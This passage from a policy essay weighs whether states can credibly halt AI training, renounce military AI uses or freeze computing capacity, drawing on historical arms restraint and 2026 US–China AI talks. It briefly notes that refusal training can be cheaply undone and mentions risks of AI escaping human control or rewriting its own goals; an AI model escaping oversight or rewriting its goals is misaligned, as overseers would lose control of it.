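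A training halt is harder to check, because the same chips can train a model or serve users. In 2024 Hickey thought that heat and unusual demand for power and water might reveal a large training run. These signs are less reliable now that companies also use enormous data centres to serve users. Inspectors would probably need access to the site, or to records of how its chips exchange data.

How easily a state can hide a training run depends on the run's size. At the earlier figures of about 0.94 kilowatts for a recent Nvidia chip, or twice that per chip with the rest of the site included, 100,000 chips need about 190 megawatts, nearly a quarter of what San Diego uses. A site with a thousand chips needs only about two megawatts and could pass for an ordinary office or factory, but it could still run tens of thousands of military agents. Better training methods would also reduce the number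 of chips and the amount of power a cheating state has to hide. If the computation needed to train a given model halved every year, then after three years 12,500 chips using 24 megawatts could train a model that originally required 100,000 chips.

An inspector who can read a company's training records can also steal its methods, which is the other half of Vaynman and Volpe's problem. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues look for ways to check large data centres without exposing such secrets. They would combine security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and sources such as whistleblowers, so that a cheat would have to defeat several methods at once. They warn that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against attack.

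Drawing on an earlier study, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the AI systems they know about obey the rules, and that there are no powerful systems they don't know about. The search for unknown systems may require tracking most of a country's large stocks of chips. Even a known model is hard to vouch for, because anyone who has its parameters can cheaply undo training that made it refuse certain requests. Hardware that could enforce limits on a model's capabilities might take several more years to develop.

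A state that holds back alone would have few of these tools. It can open its own data centres to visitors, but it has no right to visit anyone else's, so it must rely on satellites, spies, customs records and whatever its rivals publish.

### How much warning

Inspection is useful to a restrained state only if it gives enough warning time to respond.

Suppose a rival has 60 large data centres and secretly converts some of them to military work. Inspectors visit six at random each month. The table shows the chance that they discover the conversion within three months.

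| Data centres converted | If inspectors always recognise military work | If they recognise it one time in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 6% |
| 10 | 97% | 46% |

Inspectors would probably catch a large conversion early if they could recognize military work. When civilian and military software look alike, the chance of catching it early falls below 50% for a conversion at ten sites and close to zero for a conversion at one. If conversion takes seven months, roughly as long as the Pentagon took to replace Claude, rivals who discover it after three months have four left to decide and act.

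Signs outside the data centre may reveal a military conversion more clearly than anything on the chips. A government that takes over a large commercial site has to move the site's customers, who will notice, and the staff may suddenly need security clearances. New weapons need test ranges and factories. Slow conversions leave more of these traces and more time to find them, which is why Vaynman and Volpe count the speed of conversion as part of distinguishability. Conversion to cyber operations leaves the fewest outward signs and is among the fastest, so a restrained state should expect the least warning when a rival converts its AI for that use.

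### Promises about power a state does not have yet

Even perfect inspection reveals only what a state is doing today. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. This kind of restraint limits how a state uses AI but still lets it develop AI at full speed. Patell and Guest hope a credible assurance would give a frightened rival less reason to attack before the AI was ready. Such an attack is one of the dangers Katzke and Futerman saw in an AI race.

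A promise is more believable if it costs something. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of costly signal:

- a public promise that would damage the state's reputation if it broke it
- a payment now that the state never gets back
- a cost that the state must bear later, whatever it does
- a cost now that the state can recover by keeping its word

A state can't prove it is peaceful simply by spending money, because an aggressive state gains more from seeming peaceful and would pay more to do so. Raising the price would therefore deter the peaceful state first. Suppose that avoiding a rival's attack is worth 10 points to either state, and that the aggressive state also gains a chance to dominate the rival later, worth another 40. Seeming peaceful is then worth 10 to the peaceful state and 50 to the aggressive one. Both would pay a price of 5, but only the aggressive state would pay 20.

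A deposit works better because the state loses it only by breaking its promise. The state could place money or chips with a third party, and the promise is in its interest if:

*deposit × chance of losing it after cheating > gain from cheating*

If a state would gain 40 by cheating, a deposit of 60 is enough to outweigh that gain, provided the state is certain to lose the deposit. If it has an even chance of taking the deposit back by force, the deposit must exceed 80. If AI makes the state so powerful that domination becomes worth 200, neither 60 nor 80 is nearly enough. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. A sum that is a fortune today might matter little to a country whose economy AI had transformed, and a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation might not care about its reputation.

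Intentions can also change, a difficulty called the type shift problem. Leaders leave office, and those who stay may want different things once domination is within reach. A rival could believe an American president and still worry about the next one. Regular diplomacy helps a little because it gives the rival fresh evidence, but leaders can easily give private assurances they don't mean.

Some governments might try to prevent aggression outright rather than merely deter it, for instance by building AI systems that always refuse to help with it. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Even a model that did could still help to invent a weapon that works without the model, or to build a successor that doesn't refuse.

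Patell and Guest also propose more modest steps, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that guide models' behaviour and giving Congress more control over the use of force. Some steps could backfire. For example, a public rule against first strikes with AI-designed weapons might convince a rival that such weapons were close.

These steps need not reassure a rival completely, because it will usually be unsure about much more than American intentions. Suppose, using invented odds, that it sees a 30% chance that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it first if so, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. The combined risk is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%. If the rival would attack only at a risk above 5%, lowering the last figure to 30% would be enough to prevent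 an attack, because the combined risk would fall to 4.5%. A rival that considered all three nearly certain would need far more reassurance than any of these measures could give.

A state's promise to halt AI training is easier to believe in one respect, because rivals don't have to trust it with the overwhelming power that further training might provide. But its intentions can still change, and a new government could quickly resume training with the chips kept as insurance. Rivals can therefore rely less on the halt if the state keeps more computing capacity in reserve.

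Patell and Guest suggest a partial solution in which a state houses many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and uses them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the state broke its word. That would reassure a rival far more than a verbal promise, but the state would depend on the host for part of its insurance. In a war, it might lose its compute just when it had good reason to end the halt.

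## When states have held back alone, and how governments answer now

States have given up weapons, or stopped arming, without a matching commitment from their rivals. Britain did so after the First World War, and the United States in 1969 and 1991. The pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 is a less clear case because both superpowers took part, though without a treaty or inspectors.

### Britain's Ten Year Rule, 1919 to 1932

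In August 1919 the British cabinet told the armed services to assume, in their planning, that the empire would not fight a great war for ten years. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Treasury, persuaded his colleagues to restart the ten years every day, so the services were always planning for another decade without a great war. Military spending fell from about £189 million in 1921–22 to about £102 million in 1932. The historian John Ferris argued in a 1987 article that the ten-year rule had little influence on the services' plans before the mid-1920s, so it explains only part of the fall.

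Britain gave up its readiness for a large war but kept one of the world's two biggest navies, along with its shipyards, steelworks and aircraft firms. The government also had little to fear at first. The Treaty of Versailles had disarmed Germany, and a 1922 treaty limited the largest British, American and Japanese warships. Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, but on a small scale.

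Japan's seizure of Manchuria in September 1931 and its attack on Shanghai a few months later led the British cabinet to drop the rule in March 1932. The cabinet warned that this did not justify more spending during the slump, and serious rearmament began only in 1934 and 1935. By then the navy had ordered so few ships for so long that much of the specialised industry had gone, and Britain had to buy armour plate from Czechoslovakia. Dropping the rule did not restore this lost capacity, and ministers wasted about two of the seven and a half years they had before war broke out.

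### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

The Soviet Union first tried to stop nuclear testing alone. In March 1958, just after finishing a long series of tests, it announced that it would hold no more, but the United States and Britain carried on. In August President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open, if the Soviets did the same. The Soviets resumed testing at the end of September, tested twice more in early November and then stopped.

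Each side gave up nuclear explosions and almost nothing else. Weapons laboratories kept designing warheads and factories kept building them, so the American stockpile roughly tripled between 1958 and 1961. Eisenhower also had reasons to stop testing that did not depend on trusting Moscow. Voters feared radioactive fallout, and his scientific advisers thought a halt would preserve an American lead in warhead design.

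The moratorium on nuclear testing lasted 34 months. Its legal basis was weak by the end, since Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, and France had begun testing in 1960. On 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests in little over two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. Such a series takes more than a few weeks to organise, so the Soviets must have prepared it during the moratorium.

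The Americans exploded a small device underground two weeks later but needed almost eight months to begin a full series of atmospheric tests. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the country had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". In 1963 he nevertheless promised not to be the first to resume atmospheric testing, and a treaty banning it followed within two months. The American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the laboratories stayed active and the country remained ready to test again.

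Being cheated did the United States little harm. It still had far more warheads than the Soviet Union, whose biggest bomb was too heavy to be much use. An eight-month delay in restarting would matter more in AI. On METR's current trend, the time horizon of a rival's AI would grow about four and a half times in that period.

### Biological weapons, 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States, whatever other countries did. The following February he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The Army destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

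American officials had struggled to find a good use for biological weapons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, and the weather makes their effects unpredictable. The United States could also threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who used germs against it. And since biological weapons are cheap compared with nuclear ones, an American programme risked showing poorer countries an affordable way to get a weapon of mass destruction. Nixon kept the defensive research at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and the drug industry still had its fermentation tanks and microbiologists.

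The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons gave nobody a right to inspect, and the Soviet Union expanded its own programme after signing it. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and medicines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

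The Soviet Union relied heavily on latent capacity to make biological weapons. Its system included plants that were supposed to start making them only when war threatened, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). A fermenter for vaccines looks much like one for anthrax, and inspectors would have the same difficulty telling civilian from military uses of AI.

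The Soviets did not believe the Americans either. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had assumed the American renunciation of biological weapons was a fraud until he toured the US sites in December 1991. The United States had stopped its program while the Soviet Union cheated for two decades, and each was at least half convinced that the other was hiding something.

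The American renunciation is still in force, and the case is useful largely because the Soviets cheated. They did so on an enormous scale, and the American nuclear deterrent still protected the United States. If they had complied, the case would show only that mutual restraint is safe. The United States could not have relied on its deterrent if it had given up something it needed to win a conventional war.

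### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

President George H. W. Bush announced on 27 September 1991 that the United States would bring home and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,150 weapons. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for use on or near a battlefield) off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer.

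A month earlier, a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev had failed, and Bush's advisers worried about who would control thousands of small Soviet warheads if the country fell apart. The American weapons had lost most of their purpose because Soviet armies were leaving central Europe. The United States kept its long-range nuclear forces, some bombs for aircraft in Europe, and a stock of nuclear cruise missiles that the navy could have put back on its submarines.

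Gorbachev replied in eight days. He promised to destroy the same kinds of ground weapons, take tactical weapons off ships and stop nuclear tests for a year, and Yeltsin made further pledges in January 1992. A treaty on the same weapons would probably have taken years, and the Soviet Union had less than three months left. But neither side could check whether the other had kept its promises, and American officials later complained that Russia had not kept all of its own. By most estimates, Russia still has between one and two thousand tactical warheads. The American withdrawal has largely lasted, although in 2018 the US government announced plans for a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, partly in answer to the Russian stockpile.

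### What the four cases have in common

| Case | Given up | Kept | What the rival did | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Year Rule | Readiness for a great war | Large navy, shipyards, aircraft firms | Germany trained secretly; Japan seized Manchuria | 1919 to 1932 | Japanese expansion |
| Test moratorium | Nuclear explosions | Laboratories, warhead production | Stopped, then secretly prepared new tests | 34 months | Soviet tests |
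| Biological weapons | The whole offensive programme | Defensive research, drug industry, nuclear weapons | Signed a ban and secretly expanded | Since 1969 | Still in force |
| 1991 withdrawals | Most short-range nuclear weapons | Long-range forces, some bombs, stored missiles | Made similar promises in eight days, then kept many warheads | Since 1991 | Mostly still in force |

In the two cases that have lasted, the government gave up something its military had little use for. All four governments had some other means of protecting themselves and kept at least part of the industry or laboratories they would need to start again. They also wanted to save money, reduce fallout, discourage poorer countries from copying a cheap weapon, or get warheads out of a collapsing state, and none of them held back mainly to set a good example.

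Resuming after a period of restraint was usually harder than it looked. Britain lost its armour makers, and the United States needed eight months to do what the Soviets had been ready to do on the first day. Britain and the United States had both kept the general capability but let the specific preparations lapse.

These four cases were chosen because a state held back, so they can disprove the claim that states never do, but they can't show how often states hold back or whether these conditions cause them to. Answering those questions also requires cases where a state chose not to hold back, such as the American decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer advised the American government not to rush to build it. Two members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, pointed out that the United States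 could respond to a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its existing atomic stockpile. The country therefore had a deterrent, and its laboratories would have allowed it to reverse a decision to hold back. President Truman still went ahead in January 1950, largely because he thought the Soviets could build one too.

The difference was how much leaders valued the weapon. They thought a bomb perhaps a thousand times as powerful might be decisive, or at least that the public would think so. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that waiting would have done the United States very little harm. He may well have been right, but Truman could not know that in 1950. A leader deciding about AI will be no better able to tell what a rival's next model can do.

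A rival may also decline to follow. The Soviet Union again stopped nuclear testing on its own in August 1985. The United States kept testing, and the Soviets resumed after 18 months. They lost little by pausing, but they did not get the American halt they wanted.

Larger studies are somewhat more encouraging about reciprocity. In *Three-Way Street* (1990), Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman used coded records of how the United States, the Soviet Union and China treated each other over about four decades of the Cold War. Governments mostly continued their existing behavior, but they also tended to return cooperation, so a sustained series of friendly moves was more likely to be returned than a single gesture. However, most of the events in such records are visits, statements and agreements rather than arms cuts, and a government can return a friendly statement while building weapons. The Soviet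 Union did this in the early 1970s, when it was building anthrax plants.

### Washington and Beijing talk

The American government has so far chosen not to hold back. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, the historian Niall Ferguson writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). An order in June asked some companies to submit powerful models for review 30 days before release, but did not require them to. When reporters asked President Trump in September whether the industry should slow down, he said the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen 2026). Johnson and Bessent gave much the same answer.

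Meanwhile, the US has held talks with China. At an earlier summit, the two countries' leaders agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, The Standard reported in *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. In September, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents, but he kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

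Xi then visited Washington, and both governments announced an incident channel and a dialogue that would meet in November. The official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), commit them to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

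Ahead of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had yet publicly explained who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

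At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, President Trump promised to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, but also said the technology had "some bad elements" and needed watching (CBS News, *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting*, 2026). President Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports both positions.

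The clearest result came the day after the meeting, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. He said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to the Reuters report *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). The agreement extends a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

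This is a real agreement on the use of AI, but neither side gives up much by it. It restricts neither training nor computing capacity, and it would allow almost every military application described so far. An army could run millions of agents on cyber operations and intelligence and still comply, provided that a person approved each major operation. Bessent did not explain what counts as major, or how either side would know that the other's officers had actually reviewed the operations they approved. Both armies presumably want people to make such decisions anyway, much as the American army had little interest in biological weapons when the United States renounced them in 1969.

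The planned dialogue has made less progress. According to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026), which relays reporting from the *South China Morning Post*, Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, apparently did not meet in Shenzhen to take it further, and the status of the dialogue and the channel was unclear in early December. Three days before the summit, the American Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

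Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs and the trade truce will take up much of the agenda. They could plausibly settle how the alert channel works. A pause would be a much bigger step, and neither government has proposed one.

### How China answers calls to slow down

Beijing first responded with suspicion when Amodei called for a slower pace in September. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", as Qi reported. The Chinese experts in the same article were blunter. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, who studies trade, called the slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

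Ma's suspicion is reasonable, since Amodei had asked for tighter chip controls in the same essay. But Ma was wrong that no company would slow down. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 30 November that his company had slowed its internal work "at a real competitive cost".

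Eric Xu of Huawei gave a different reason for refusing. He said Chinese laboratories could not yet perceive the risks that American ones report, and should build faster (Stan 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). If he is right, the United States, as the leader, has begun to see a shared danger, while China, as the follower, sees mostly a gap to close. In the earlier payoff tables, the follower would cheat under those conditions. The difference might shrink as Chinese models improve and start to behave in the same worrying ways. But the two countries would then agree on the danger only after both had built dangerous systems, which would be an uncomfortable basis for a treaty.

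Chinese officials had been preparing for some of the same risks that Anthropic's researchers described, The Straits Times reported in September in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). China has no comprehensive AI law yet, but in May the government said it was working faster on one, according to Kanchwala. The law would build on existing rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, so it would probably regulate how companies use AI more than it would limit their models' capabilities.

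On 2 December several senior Chinese experts discussed the American proposals at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace instead of a few company chiefs. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules have not stopped innovation. At the same forum, according to the official account, Xinhua's *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (2026), Harry Shum, who chairs the council of one of the host universities, said the question about AI had moved from what it can do to what it should do.

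Gao would still restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, Kanchwala reports, though most headlines missed this exception. Amodei's latest essay proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The two disagree about slowing AI in general, but both would restrict some of the systems that worry them most. Such a limit would be hard to apply. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the boundaries they set for it.

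Gong suggested that the two governments start with an easier step, agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report. China has called its dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)), so it has at least a diplomatic reason to take part.

When a reporter asked on 8 December about Amodei's call for a global, verifiable pause, Mao Ning of China's foreign ministry neither accepted nor rejected it. She spoke of finding the right level of regulation, preventing AI from getting out of control, and "genuine multilateralism", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). Her tone was softer than in September, though her words would fit almost any policy.

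### Which conditions AI meets

The table applies the conditions from the historical cases to the three kinds of restraint. The judgements are for a state with nuclear weapons. A state without them would have to rely on an ally to meet the second condition.

| Condition | Halting training | Refusing military applications | Freezing computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | No, above all for hacking | For some uses | No |
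| Another deterrent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Easy way back | Yes, for a pause of months | Months for office software, years for complex weapons | No |
| Reasons to stop anyway | Strong for anyone who fears losing control of AI | Strong where AI is unreliable | Local opposition, electricity prices |

A halt to training most resembles the test moratorium. The laboratories, staff and equipment all remain, and the state gives up only the next step. Unlike Eisenhower, though, it would be giving up something of high and rising military value. A six-week pause would set the state back little, since a rival on METR's trend would improve its models' time horizon by about 30% in that time. A year's pause would set it back much further. The lesson of 1961 is that a state should keep its next training run prepared throughout the pause, so that it can restart within days. The Americans had failed to do this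 with their tests.

Renouncing a military use of AI can resemble Nixon's decision only if the state can do without that use. Letting AI decide on its own to launch a nuclear weapon is the obvious example, and lethal autonomous weapons built on today's language models may be another, given the doubts about their reliability. A state could renounce these even if it expected its rival to cheat for twenty years. No major power seems likely to renounce hacking on those terms, because models already find weaknesses quickly and a cheat would leave few traces. A general ban on military AI therefore fails the first condition, but a short list of renounced uses might meet all four.

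A freeze on computing capacity is the hardest form of restraint to defend. As under the Ten Year Rule, the state could reverse its policy quickly but would then wait years for chip factories, power lines and buildings. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If it froze its total while China's grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent global rate, the lead would be gone in about two years. China's compute may well grow more slowly, because the country is short of chips. A freeze would be even worse for China, since it would lock in the sevenfold gap.

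The United States may nevertheless end up with a small version of this third policy without choosing it. Polls find that 76% of Americans want AI regulated, and Ferguson cites a count in which local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth $156 billion in 2025. He expects a higher number for 2026. The $156 billion is under 2% of the $9 trillion that he thinks the industry might spend in five years, so the effect on the country's total compute is still slight. But the people blocking these projects are worried about electricity bills and noise rather than China, so warnings of a lost race may do little to change their minds.
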